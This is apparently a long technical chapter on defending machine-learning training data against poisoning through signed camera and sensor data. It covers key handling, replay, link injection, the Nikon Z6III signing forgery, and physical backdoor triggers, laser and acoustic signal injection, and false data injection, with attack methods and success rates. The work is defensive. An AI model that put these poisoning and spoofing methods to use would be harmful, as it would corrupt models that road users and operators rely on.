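The publisher of a web dataset can hash a picture only after downloading it, and the website's owner may have poisoned it by then. The highways department can start guarding against tampering earlier, because its own cameras can sign each photograph as soon as they take it.

### From a factory key to a training check

The process starts in the factory, where a protected part of the camera generates a secret key and a matching public key. The hardware is designed so that the secret key never leaves that part. The manufacturer reads out the public key and signs a certificate stating that it belongs to a genuine camera of a particular model.

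When the camera takes a photograph, it hashes the pixels and signs the hash together with some other facts:

signature = Sign<sub>SK</sub>(H(R), t, c, f)

R is the reading (here the pixels), H is the hash function, SK is the secret key and t is the time. The counter c goes up by one with each photograph, and f is a hash of the camera's firmware (its built-in software). Because one signature covers R, t, c and f, an attacker can't attach the time of one photograph to the pixels of another.

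Before a photograph enters the dataset, the department's server makes five checks:

1. The manufacturer issued the camera's certificate and has not revoked it.
2. The public key is on the department's own list of cameras.
3. The signature matches the pixels and the other signed facts.
4. The time is plausible and the counter value is new.
5. The firmware hash belongs to a version the department has approved.

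The second check is needed because the certificate shows only that a camera is genuine. Without the second check, an attacker could buy the same model, photograph anything and upload the image with a valid signature and certificate.

The fifth check depends on hardware, because altered firmware could report the hash of the approved version. To prevent this, a small program in permanent memory hashes the firmware before starting it and passes the result directly to the signing hardware.

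### Replayed photographs

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to copy a signed photograph and send it again, which is called a replay. The pixels and signature are genuine, so the third check passes. The attacker could send a few chosen photographs hundreds of times to make the model train on them far more than on the rest. A haulage firm could also replay pictures of an empty road in place of new ones that show its lorries.

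The counter lets the server detect simple copies. Once the server has accepted photograph 5,001 from camera 114, it rejects any later delivery with that number. It should keep a list of all the numbers it has received, not just the highest, because a mobile network may deliver files out of order. The list also shows which photographs are missing. If 5,002 to 5,040 never arrive, someone may be choosing which clean pictures reach the model. The camera has to store the counter where nobody can reset it to an earlier value, for example by cutting the power or reinstalling old firmware.

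A counter can't show when the camera took a photograph. Someone who controls the network could hold back every photograph for a month and then deliver them all in the right order. The camera's clock would reveal the delay, but only if nobody has reset it.

The server can solve this problem by sending the camera a new random 128-bit number, called a challenge, which the camera includes in its next signature. Nobody could have guessed the number in advance, so the camera must have signed after the server sent the challenge and before the server received the photograph. If the department sends a new challenge every ten minutes and rejects photographs that carry an old one, it can date each signature to within little more than ten minutes. A camera that loses its connection can't receive new challenges, so the department can date its photographs only roughly.

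Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode that Apple (2026) introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, uses a similar method. The phone requests a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average worldwide, and the last one received before a photograph sets the earliest time it could have been taken. After taking the photograph, the phone requests another signed time, which sets the latest. If Apple can't verify the first one, it uses 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature didn't exist before then, according to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

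### Two designs from 2010

Researchers first proposed trusted sensors for projects in which volunteers collect data with their phones. In *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, Dua, Bulusu and colleagues warned that volunteers might poison the shared data, make up readings together or invent extra identities. They proposed adding a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and can report which software a device has loaded.

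In *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010), Microsoft researchers Saroiu and Wolman compared two designs for protecting sensor readings from phone owners who have a reason to lie, for instance about where they were or what a photograph showed. The first needs no new hardware beyond a TPM and runs the software that reads the sensor in a virtual machine, away from the owner's other programs. The second builds the security hardware into the sensor, which signs its own readings. They considered the first design less secure but easier to adopt.

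Manufacturers can sign data in the sensor or in the main processor. Signing in the main processor uses parts that most devices already have, but the data has to reach the processor unaltered.

### The link between the sensor chip and the processor

A camera's sensor chip sends its readings to the main processor over a short link, which in most devices uses a standard called CSI-2. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that CSI-2 in its basic form neither encrypts the data nor checks where it came from.

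An attacker can exploit this with an openly sold adapter that converts an ordinary computer's output into a CSI-2 signal. The attacker unplugs the camera's sensor, connects the adapter in its place and plays a generated video of lorries with green triangles. The processor treats the video as the sensor's output and signs it. The attacker needs to open the camera, but a roadside camera may be unattended for months.

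Keeping the secret key in a separate chip doesn't prevent this attack. According to The Phoblographer, Leica puts a dedicated chip on the camera's motherboard, while most other makers add signing through firmware. A dedicated chip should make the key harder to steal, but if the pixels still reach the chip over an ordinary link, it will sign whatever the adapter sends.

| Where the camera signs | Pictures injected on the link | Pictures altered by compromised camera software |
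|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera software | Get a valid signature | Get a valid signature |
| Protected area of the main processor, ordinary link | Get a valid signature | Rejected |
| Protected area of the main processor, authenticated link | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sensor chip | Rejected | Rejected |

The second and third rows apply when the pixels go straight into the protected area and any processing before signing happens there. All the rejections depend on the hardware working as intended.

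The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind CSI-2, has published a security framework that authenticates the link. It was designed mainly for cars, whose driving computers need authentic camera data. The sensor and processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then attaches a message authentication code, a short value computed from the data and a secret that the two chips share. If someone changes the data in transit, the code no longer matches. Each frame also carries a sequence number or another value that never repeats, so the processor can reject a recorded frame if it is sent again.

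An attacker might also tamper with the commands sent to the sensor, for example by shortening the exposure at night so that dark lorries disappear from the images. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a December 2025 addition to the framework that protects these commands.

Only someone who has the shared secret can check a message authentication code, so the department's server cannot use it. The processor has to check the code and then sign the picture so that outsiders can verify it. Jang's design does this inside a trusted execution environment, which decrypts and processes the picture, signs it and attaches a C2PA record.

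### Signing on the sensor chip

Signing on the sensor chip means fewer components have to be trusted, because the main processor never handles unsigned pixels. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes placing a signing chip immediately after the circuit that converts electrical charge into numbers, but describes signing in the image processor as more practical.

Apple has now put signing into the sensor of a mass-market phone. When the user selects the reference mode, the sensor restarts with verified firmware and signs the pixels immediately after capture. The sensor's firmware can't change them. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, summarise the two signatures as

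σ<sub>S</sub> = Sign<sub>sensor</sub>(R, h)

σ<sub>E</sub> = Sign<sub>enclave</sub>(H(σ<sub>S</sub>), M)

The sensor signs the raw pixels together with a hash of the time and device records. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, then signs a hash of the first signature together with details the sensor doesn't have, such as the focal length. Since the second signature covers the first, nobody can move these details to another photograph. Each chip has its own key, and a record signed by Apple links the two keys, so a checker can detect if someone has moved the sensor to another phone.

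Each raw pixel usually measures only red, green or blue, so software has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring pixels to make a normal picture. Apple sends the signed pixels to its own servers, which check the signatures, produce a JPEG and sign that. The department could instead process the raw files from its cameras on a machine it controls, and record the step as it does for resizing. At 10 bits per pixel, a raw photograph of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes about 2.6 megabytes, so two million of them would need about 5 terabytes.

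Apple's servers can process the pixels only when they are unencrypted. Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the system to test how much its checks would reveal about misuse. Two server programs returned identical JPEGs for 27 photographs and passed the same attestation checks, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct a 64 by 64 version of each photograph. They don't claim Apple does this, but the department would have to consider the risk before sending pictures of drivers and number plates to an outside server.

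Apple's design also withholds information that a training pipeline needs. To protect photographers in dangerous places, it prevents outsiders from telling whether two reference images came from the same phone. If the vendor of the snow scenes supplied 40,000 reference images, the department couldn't group them by phone to test each group's effect on the model, or tell whether 300 suspicious pictures came from one device. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that it keeps a private record of which sensor took each photograph. Apple can therefore revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor, but the department would depend on Apple to do it. Rechsteiner adds that people need a recent Apple operating system to view reference images, which is awkward for a training server running Linux.

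### Time and energy

Signatures are small. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), another proposal for cameras that sign their pictures, uses a 64-byte signature. The camera performs the slow public-key calculation only once per picture, on a short hash, but it has to process every pixel to compute the hash or message authentication code.

Jang measured this second cost on a prototype made from a Sony camera module, a Raspberry Pi computer and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. Computing the authentication code for one frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles. Video at 30 frames per second would need

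10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second

or a clock speed of at least 300 MHz, which was more than his circuit could manage. He concludes that protecting high-resolution video in real time requires dedicated cryptographic hardware.

Jang's result may reflect the design of his circuit more than the limits of FPGAs in general. AES-CMAC, the method he used, processes data in 16-byte blocks. At 10 bits per pixel, a frame has about 185,000 blocks, so his circuit took about 54 cycles per block. A common hardware design needs about 11, which would lower the required clock speed to about 61 MHz. The department's cameras also take single photographs, and Jang's circuit would process one in a fifth of a second even at 50 MHz.

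Battery-powered sensors have less energy available for signing. Suppose the department also trains a model to predict ice, using road temperatures from sensors that run on coin cells. If computing a signature takes 100 milliseconds and draws 20 milliwatts, each signature uses 2 millijoules. Signing one reading per minute would use about 1,050 joules in a year, over 40% of the roughly 2,400 joules in a coin cell, not counting the energy needed to transmit the signatures.

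The sensor could instead collect an hour of readings in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. On the same assumptions, this would take about 18 joules a year. But readings would wait in memory for up to an hour before the sensor signed them, which would give an intruder time to change them.

A sensor can instead attach a message authentication code to each reading, which usually takes far less energy than a public-key signature. A better-protected roadside hub can check the codes from many sensors and sign the readings on their behalf. However, the hub holds the sensors' secret keys, so anyone who breaks into it can forge readings from all of them.

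### A misused key in the Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera with firmware 2.00, released on 27 August 2025. Nikon said in its announcement that users could request a certificate through its online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and load it onto the camera. The feature was officially in beta, but anyone with the camera could ask to use it.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made a Nikon Z6III sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his method. He owned two Z6IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. He used the other to take a raw photograph of a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera.

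The Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode that combines several photographs into one and lets the user choose a raw file from the memory card as the first exposure. Horshack chose the photograph from the other camera and took the second exposure with the lens cap on, which gave a black frame. He set the camera to keep the brighter of the two values at each point, so the black frame left the first photograph unchanged. The camera signed the result, and a public verification site run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA, accepted it as genuine.

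Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, PetaPixel reported. Over the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. This time, instead of taking a photograph, he wrote a program that converts ordinary image files into Nikon's raw format and inserted the converted picture into a raw file from his second camera. He then repeated the multiple-exposure trick, which produced an exact digital copy of the AI image with a valid signature. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, he planned to publish the conversion program, which would have saved others the hardest part of the work.

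Later in September, Nikon told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the feature. As a result, even honest photographers could no longer use their signatures as proof of origin.

The revocation didn't stop the forgeries at once. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera lost its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud, so an owner who stayed offline could go on signing. Several checking tools also still accepted the forged pictures because they didn't look up revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used checking program, to make it the default.

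Nikon switched off its own verification service for all its cameras, according to heise's *Photo news*. The column says the damage was probably small, since few people used the system yet, and suggests that camera makers test one another's new firmware for such flaws before release. That would be worth doing, because Horshack needed only a second camera and a lens cap for his first forgery.

The service had still not returned by August 2026, almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October, but the change list in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) has no entry for C2PA or signing. Other makers still offer the feature. Sony charges $24.99 a year for a signing licence that, as of December 2026, covers still pictures but not video,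 according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

### Stolen keys from Canon and Nikon cameras

Nikon's earlier authentication system had failed differently. The security firm ElcomSoft announced in November 2010 that it had broken Canon's system for proving that photographs were original, and in April 2011 that it had broken Nikon's. Jang explains that ElcomSoft extracted the secret signing keys from the cameras' firmware.

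Someone with a stolen key can sign any number of files without a camera. The maker has to replace the key, and if the new one is also stored in ordinary firmware, an attacker can extract it the same way. The right defence is to generate keys inside protected hardware.

It wouldn't have stopped Horshack's method. He didn't break the Z6III's cryptography or extract its key, and each forgery had to pass through a camera with a certificate. If one of the department's cameras had the same flaw, a forged picture would pass all five of the server's checks. The certificate would be valid, the camera would be on the list, the signature would match, and the counter would go up as usual. The firmware would also be the approved version, because the flaw is in that version. A fresh challenge wouldn't help either, because the camera would sign it along with the forged picture.

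### Rules for signing and revocation

The department should therefore find out which of a camera's functions can use the signing key. Ideally, the camera uses the key to sign only pixels that have just come from the sensor. Many cameras can also combine exposures, convert stored raw files or retouch pictures, and a roadside camera may have a test function that sends a stored image. Each of these functions can turn a file from elsewhere into a signed photograph.

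PetaPixel suggested two remedies for the Z6III. Nikon could make the multiple-exposure mode reject unsigned files, or stop the camera from signing multiple exposures at all. The second is better for training data, because it is simpler to test and the department has no use for multiple exposures. A maker that still wants to sign them could use a separate key with its own certificate. Had Nikon done this, it could have revoked the multiple-exposure certificates without revoking those for ordinary photographs.

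*The Birthmark Standard* has the camera label each picture as raw sensor data, validated content or modified content, and record the hash of the picture from which it was made. A pipeline could use these labels to accept only raw data. But the labels are only as reliable as the firmware that writes them, so a camera with the Z6III's flaw might label an imported file as raw.

Someone must also be responsible for checking revocation, and the Nikon case shows that the department can't rely on the camera or a tool's default settings for this. The department should turn the check on and test it with a photograph whose certificate has been revoked. If the revocation service doesn't respond, the server should set the photograph aside until it does. Otherwise an attacker could get past the check by blocking the connection. Training is usually weeks away, so the delay does little harm.

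The department should check every certificate when a picture arrives and again before each training run. A forged Z6III picture that arrived on 3 September 2025 would have passed the first check, because Nikon hadn't yet revoked any certificates. Repeating the check takes little work because there are far fewer cameras than photographs. If a certificate has been revoked, the department would have to decide what to do about any models already trained on pictures signed with it.

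If a thief copies a camera's key in June, the department can still trust the camera's photographs from May, but only if it can prove that the camera signed them before the theft. The thief can put any date in a new signature, so the proof must come from outside the camera, such as the server's record of when each photograph arrived. Such a record wouldn't have made any of the Z6III's photographs trustworthy, because the flaw was there from the first day.

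The department keeps a list of its own cameras, so it can remove camera 114 as soon as a maintenance worker finds the casing open, without waiting for the manufacturer. It has no such list for the vendor's snow scenes and must rely on the makers of whatever cameras the photographers used.

### Sensors that cannot sign

Most of the department's two million photographs probably come from cameras that can't sign their images. Many of the microphones, radar units and temperature sensors that supply training data elsewhere probably can't sign their data either. Replacing all these devices would be expensive, and new cameras can't add signatures to old photographs.

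Discarding unsigned data would often make the model worse. Busy roads tend to get new equipment first, so a dataset of signed photographs might contain hardly any country lanes and even less snow than before. Limiting unsigned data to a small share gives little protection. In a dataset of two million photographs, a 1% limit would still allow 20,000 unsigned ones, and a backdoor may need only a few hundred.

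When a sensor can't sign its own data, it makes sense to sign the data as early as possible and record where the protection begins. A small computer in the cabinet beside an old camera can hash and sign each photograph as it arrives over the cable. This protects the photograph on the mobile network and in storage, but not from someone who opens the cabinet or tampers with the camera. The provenance record should show that the computer in the cabinet signed the photograph, so that nobody later mistakes it for one signed in the sensor. The department can only hash photographs already in storage as they are now and note that their earlier history is unknown.

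These records help the department decide where to look for poisoned photographs. Suppose that 1.9 million photographs carry sensor signatures and 100,000 do not, and that an intruder has uploaded 300 poisoned ones from a laptop. All 300 must be among the unsigned photographs, where they make up 0.3% of the images, compared with 0.015% of the whole collection. Reviewers who check 1,000 unsigned photographs at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 14% if they pick 1,000 from the whole collection. They should still check some of the signed photographs, because a genuine camera will also sign a picture of a staged scene or a screen.

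## False signals captured by genuine sensors

A camera's signature covers the pixels it recorded, but the scene may be deceptive. An attacker can therefore get misleading photographs into the highways department's dataset without stealing a key or altering a file. The attacker can stage a scene or use a physical trigger, a real object that the model learns as a cue for the wrong answer. In signal injection, the attacker aims energy such as laser light or sound at a sensor to change its reading. The last row of the table involves LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses.

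| | What is there | What the sensor records |
|---|---|---|
| Staged scene | A screen showing a lorry | A lorry |
| Physical trigger | A lorry with a green triangle on its door | A lorry with a green triangle on its door |
| Signal injection | A pedestrian in front of a LiDAR | An empty road |

The photograph of the physical trigger is accurate, so the harm usually comes from a false label.

### Photographs of screens

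Horshack needed a flaw in the Nikon Z6III to get an exact copy of an AI-generated picture signed. But anyone can get a slightly worse copy signed by a camera without a flaw, by photographing the picture on a sharp screen in a dark room. With a roadside camera, putting a printed board in front of the lens would have the same effect.

A photograph of a screen often contains traces of the screen. The screen's grid of coloured dots interferes with the camera's grid of pixels and can produce moiré, a pattern of wavy bands. A program can search for these bands, or for reflections from the glass. But the attacker can blur the bands by putting the screen slightly out of focus, or avoid them by photographing a good print instead. A detector built from examples of one kind of screen will probably do worse on others.

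Measuring depth is harder to defeat. If a camera has two lenses, an object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift in pixels is

shift = f × B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and Z is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, a lorry 30 metres away shifts by 5 pixels. A screen half a metre away shifts by 300. The attacker would need a separate, carefully matched picture for each lens.

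The department also knows what each of its fixed cameras should show. A staged picture has to match the lamp posts, the weather and the shadows at that hour, and a lorry that passes camera 114 should reach the next camera a few minutes later. These checks don't work on the vendor's snow scenes, which come from places the department doesn't know.

### Everyday objects as triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested whether ordinary objects could trigger backdoors in face-recognition models. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, who wore no trigger in 535 photographs and one of seven objects in the rest. To create each backdoor, they chose a target person and used that person's name to label photographs of anyone wearing the object. They then adapted existing face-recognition models to the data.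 The table shows results for one of their three models.

| Object | Attack success with 25% of the data poisoned | Attack success when the attacker supplied photographs of only 10 of 75 people | Share of poisoned photographs that Tran and colleagues' filter found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 85% | 44% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 97% | 43% |
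| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 44% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% | 41% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 45% |
| Earrings | 69% | – | – |

Earrings worked badly as triggers because the models relied mostly on the middle of the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate to 81%. Someone who wants to poison a lorry detector would presumably have to put the trigger on a part of the lorry that the model relies on.

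The researchers conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15–25% of the data. Their training set had only about 428 clean photographs, so that meant adding roughly 75 to 143 poisoned ones. The same share would seem prohibitive for a dataset of two million photographs, but the study changed the number and share of poisoned photographs together, so it can't show which of them matters.

All these attacks depended on false labels, which an honest second annotator could have caught. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tried attacks with correct labels. In the simplest, they added unedited photographs of the target person in sunglasses, hoping the model would mistake another person in sunglasses for the target. When these made up 10% of the target's photographs, the attack failed completely for four of five pairs of people. It worked 81.5%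 of the time for the fifth, probably because the target already wore similar glasses in some of the clean photographs.

Dao and colleagues' strongest attack worked at least 97.8% of the time for all five pairs. It used photographs of the target without sunglasses and changed each brightness value by up to 16 levels out of 255. If the camera had already signed the photographs, the signature check would have exposed those changes. An attacker could try to evade the check by photographing the edited picture on a screen, but glare and blur might destroy such faint changes, and Dao and colleagues didn't test this. The same attack was much weaker outside face recognition. When they used a tennis ball to make a model mistake cats for other animals, it worked at most about 36% of the time.

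Signing data in the sensor therefore seems to remove the best way to plant a physical trigger in correctly labelled samples. A lorry firm that paints green triangles on its doors will probably achieve little unless somebody also falsifies the labels.

Other researchers have extended physical-trigger attacks from face models to object detectors. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes attacks that used traffic cones and shop-bought T-shirts as triggers, and says only one published defence was designed for physical triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as its trigger and trains the backdoor to work at different distances and positions.

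Evidence is mixed on whether an attacker can draw the trigger on training pictures and use the real object later. Wenger and colleagues found that this worked for sunglasses and bandanas, but *BadDet+* (2026) cites work in which artificial triggers carried over poorly to real traffic signs.

*LaserGuider* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the success of a laser-pointer attack depends on how the laser spots are drawn in the poisoned pictures. The researchers drew coloured spots on 806 of 16,130 pictures of traffic signs and labelled all 806 as the same kind of sign. They then shone real laser pointers at signs from more than 30 metres away and photographed the signs with a phone. At first the attack worked less than 40% of the time. After they adjusted the size, position, transparency and brightness of the drawn spots, it worked 90.5% to 95.3% of the time, depending on the colour.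 They made these adjustments using the same photographs they used to measure success, so the rate on other signs could be lower.

### Sound, electrical interference and laser pulses

A laser spot on a road sign is really there, and the camera records it correctly. Signal injection instead exploits a sensor's response to something it was not meant to measure, or its inability to distinguish injected light from real echoes.

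An accelerometer, for example, contains a tiny moving part that shifts when the device speeds up or shakes. Sound at the right pitch makes the part vibrate even if the device is still. *Siren Song* (2025), which reports successful attacks on the accelerometers in virtual-reality headsets, gives the reading as the true acceleration plus a wave:

reading(t) = s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ)

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, and A, F and φ are the strength, frequency and timing of the false signal. The false signal is a wave that averages out to zero, but because a digital sensor takes separate samples, it can record the wave as a constant or slowly changing acceleration. Suppose the sensor takes 200 samples a second and the sound vibrates 4,000 times a second. The sound completes exactly 20 cycles between samples, so every sample catches it at the same point in its cycle, and the wave looks like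 a constant acceleration. At 4,001 vibrations a second, it looks like a slow shake that repeats once a second. Taking samples at slightly random times turns the false acceleration into noise.

Sound can also change what a camera photographs. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to disturb the gyroscope in a motorised camera mount. The mount then turns the camera in the wrong direction, and the camera takes and signs a genuine photograph of the wrong place.

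In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that sound and radio interference usually work only at short range and often require bulky or expensive equipment. Lasers can reach further, and researchers have used them to inject false sounds into microphones from 25 metres away.

Some of the most realistic experiments concern LiDAR. It calculates the distance to an object as

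d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time the pulse takes to go out and return. If an attacker floods the sensor with laser pulses, it can no longer pick out the real echo, and the object disappears from its record.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues spoofed the LiDAR of a moving car on a private test road. Their roadside equipment used an infrared camera to find the car's LiDAR and a motor to aim two laser beams at it. It could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Against one model of LiDAR, it hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed. In a separate test at 5 km/h, a self-driving vehicle under attack ran into an inflatable car.

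### From a false reading to a poisoned dataset

Most signal-injection experiments target systems in operation, such as a car on the road or a headset in use. The same equipment might also be able to poison training data, but this is an inference. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes that attackers can compromise the sensors that supply a training set, but it doesn't test this on real sensors. Sato and colleagues didn't train a model on their false readings either.

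An attacker could plausibly use false LiDAR signals to poison training data. In an indoor test, Sato and colleagues kept their attack going for more than 100 seconds. A LiDAR that records ten frames a second would capture about 1,000 false frames in that time. These frames would be nearly identical, though, so they might teach a model much less than 1,000 separate scenes would.

An attacker might do more harm through the labels. Suppose the department saves money by using a program to label photographs based on LiDAR readings taken at the same moment. If someone hides a lorry from the LiDAR, the program will label a genuine photograph of the lorry "empty road", even though both sensors sign their readings correctly.

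### Random laser pulses as a challenge

The random number that the department's server sends to a camera shows when the camera signed, but not whether the light reaching the camera was genuine. LiDAR can better detect false signals because it sends out its own light. It can make its pulses unpredictable and accept only echoes that match them.

Some commercial LiDARs send pulses in pairs and appear to vary the gap between them. Sato and colleagues defeated this by sending false pulses at a high rate. One model they tested used gaps of 250 to 450 nanoseconds. They sent a pulse about every 42 nanoseconds, so some pair of false pulses was always spaced within about 21 nanoseconds of the LiDAR's gap. In an indoor test, this removed 96% of the points in the area under attack.

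Several of the same researchers have since built a LiDAR chip that is harder to fool. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose varying the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap. For each measurement k, the LiDAR accepts a pair of echoes only if

|gap received − Δt<sub>k</sub>| ≤ τ and |strength ratio received − r<sub>k</sub>| ≤ ε

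where Δt<sub>k</sub> and r<sub>k</sub> are the gap and ratio it sent, and τ and ε are small tolerances. A distant or dark object weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio survives the journey. An attacker has to match both values without knowing either in advance.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, this check protected 73% of the measurements under attack, compared with none without it. The result is preliminary because the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They haven't yet shown the chip rejecting false pulses as they arrive. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't stop an attacker who captures the LiDAR's own pulses and sends them back. It also wouldn't detect a cardboard lorry, because the echoes from it are genuine.

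### Three thermometers that agree

If several sensors measure the same thing, the department can check whether their readings are consistent. Suppose it has three thermometers in one stretch of road to supply data for its ice-prediction model. The general form of the problem is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the world and e is ordinary measurement error. The matrix H maps each state to the readings the sensors should give. In this case x is a single number, the road temperature. Each thermometer should read that number, so H is a column of three ones.

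The checker finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings z. For three equally accurate thermometers, x̂ is the average reading. The checker then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that no state can produce. It reports a fault if the size of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

| | Readings (°C) | Best estimate | Residual | Size of residual |
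|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −2.1, −2.0, −1.9 | −2.0 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.14 |
| One thermometer shifted by 5 °C | 2.9, −2.0, −1.9 | −0.33 | 3.23, −1.67, −1.57 | 3.96 |
| All three shifted by 5 °C | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.14 |

The check easily catches a single bad thermometer. But if all three are wrong by the same amount, the residual doesn't change, and the department records an icy road as three degrees above freezing.

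Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any system of this form. Suppose the attacker picks a false change in the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. The best estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones will too. For the thermometers, c is 5 and Hc is (5, 5, 5). The false readings are what accurate sensors would report on a warmer road.

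H is easy to guess for three thermometers, but in a power grid it depends on the layout of the lines, and the attacker has to know it and also control the right meters. Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually shift one chosen quantity by controlling only ten of them.

An attacker might not have to reach each thermometer separately. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes how an attacker in another room can alter sensor readings by sending interference through power and ground wiring. Xiao and colleagues warn that extra sensors don't protect against this interference, because it can spread along the wiring to all of them. Neither work shows an attacker shifting three road thermometers by exactly 5 °C, but identical devices on one power supply seem the most likely to fail together.

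### Sensors with different weaknesses

The department could add an infrared thermometer on a pole, with its own battery. H would then have four ones, and an undetectable shift of 5 °C would have to change all four readings. If the attacker can't reach the new sensor and it still reads −2.0, the size of the residual rises to 4.33 and the checker reports a fault.

However, it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The best estimate is now 1.75 °C, and the infrared thermometer is furthest from it. A program that removes the most inconsistent sensor would discard the only one with a correct reading. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in power grids, where several related errors can make a good meter look like the worst.

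Xiao and colleagues describe one proposal for a dummy sensor, a circuit that responds to electrical interference as the real sensor does but not to what that sensor measures. The department could install a dummy thermometer that always reads zero in normal conditions. If it suddenly reads 5, the wiring is at fault. The dummy wouldn't react if someone warmed the road with a lamp, because the thermometers would then be measuring a real temperature.

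A weighing sensor in the road would be a useful second source of data to check photographs against. It would register nothing if someone held a picture of a lorry in front of the camera. It would also expose a bribed labeller who labelled a lorry as a car, since a vehicle that weighs 18 tonnes is unlikely to be a car. The attacker would have to falsify the weight reading as well as the image, which generally takes different equipment.

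Using several sensors helps catch false signals only if the department compares their readings before combining them. Many systems merge the readings into one estimate and give more weight to whichever sensor seems most precise. Xiao and colleagues cite an attack on a self-driving system that combined satellite positioning, LiDAR and motion sensors. When the LiDAR and motion readings were uncertain, the system relied mainly on the satellite signal, so a false signal could determine the combined estimate.

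### Limits for each place and device

The department can also limit how much one camera contributes. Suppose 500 cameras supply the two million photographs, and 1% of these, or 20,000, show lorries, an average of 40 per camera. If the department accepts at most 80 lorry photographs from each camera, someone who stages scenes at one camera can add no more than 80, and would need four cameras to add 250.

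The limit should apply to each place as well as each device, because two cameras at one junction will both photograph the same cardboard lorry. It will do little to stop a real lorry that carries a trigger past a hundred cameras and adds one photograph at each. Even 80 may be too many, since Wenger and colleagues' attacks used as few as about 75 poisoned photographs, and Dahme reported success with 48 changed labels, although his evidence is weak.

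A lower limit would make the department discard data it needs. If most of the snow in its area falls on one mountain pass, the cameras there will reach any limit first, and the department will throw out real snow scenes while looking for more elsewhere.

Rejecting inconsistent readings has a similar drawback, because sensors also disagree when something unusual really happens. On a clear night, a road can lose heat to the sky and become several degrees colder than the air above it. The road thermometers might read −2 °C and the air thermometer 3 °C. A rule that rejects any difference above 4 °C would delete that night's data, and the model would not learn that ice can form when the air is above freezing.

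It is safer to set such samples aside for a person to review. If the sensors disagree about 0.5% of the department's photographs, there are 10,000 to check, which would take one person about four working weeks at a minute each. The reviewer can then keep the strange but genuine photographs, which are often the kinds least represented in the training data.

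## Finding and removing poisoned data after a source is compromised

Suppose a maintenance worker finds the casing of camera 114 open, and a technician confirms that someone has copied the camera's signing key. The highways department revokes the key at once, so its server will reject any new photograph signed with that key. But the camera has already delivered about ten photographs a day for 400 days. The department trained model A on day 300 and model B on day 380, each from scratch on every photograph it had by then, so both models' training data included photographs from camera 114.

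Revoking the key doesn't change either model, so the department also has to find everything signed with the key, work out which photographs the thief could have forged, and decide what to do about the models trained on them.

### From one key to every affected model

The search starts with the key and moves forward through the pipeline, using a different record at each step.

| Record | What the department looks up | What it finds |
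|---|---|---|
| Arrival log | Photographs signed with the key | 4,000 originals |
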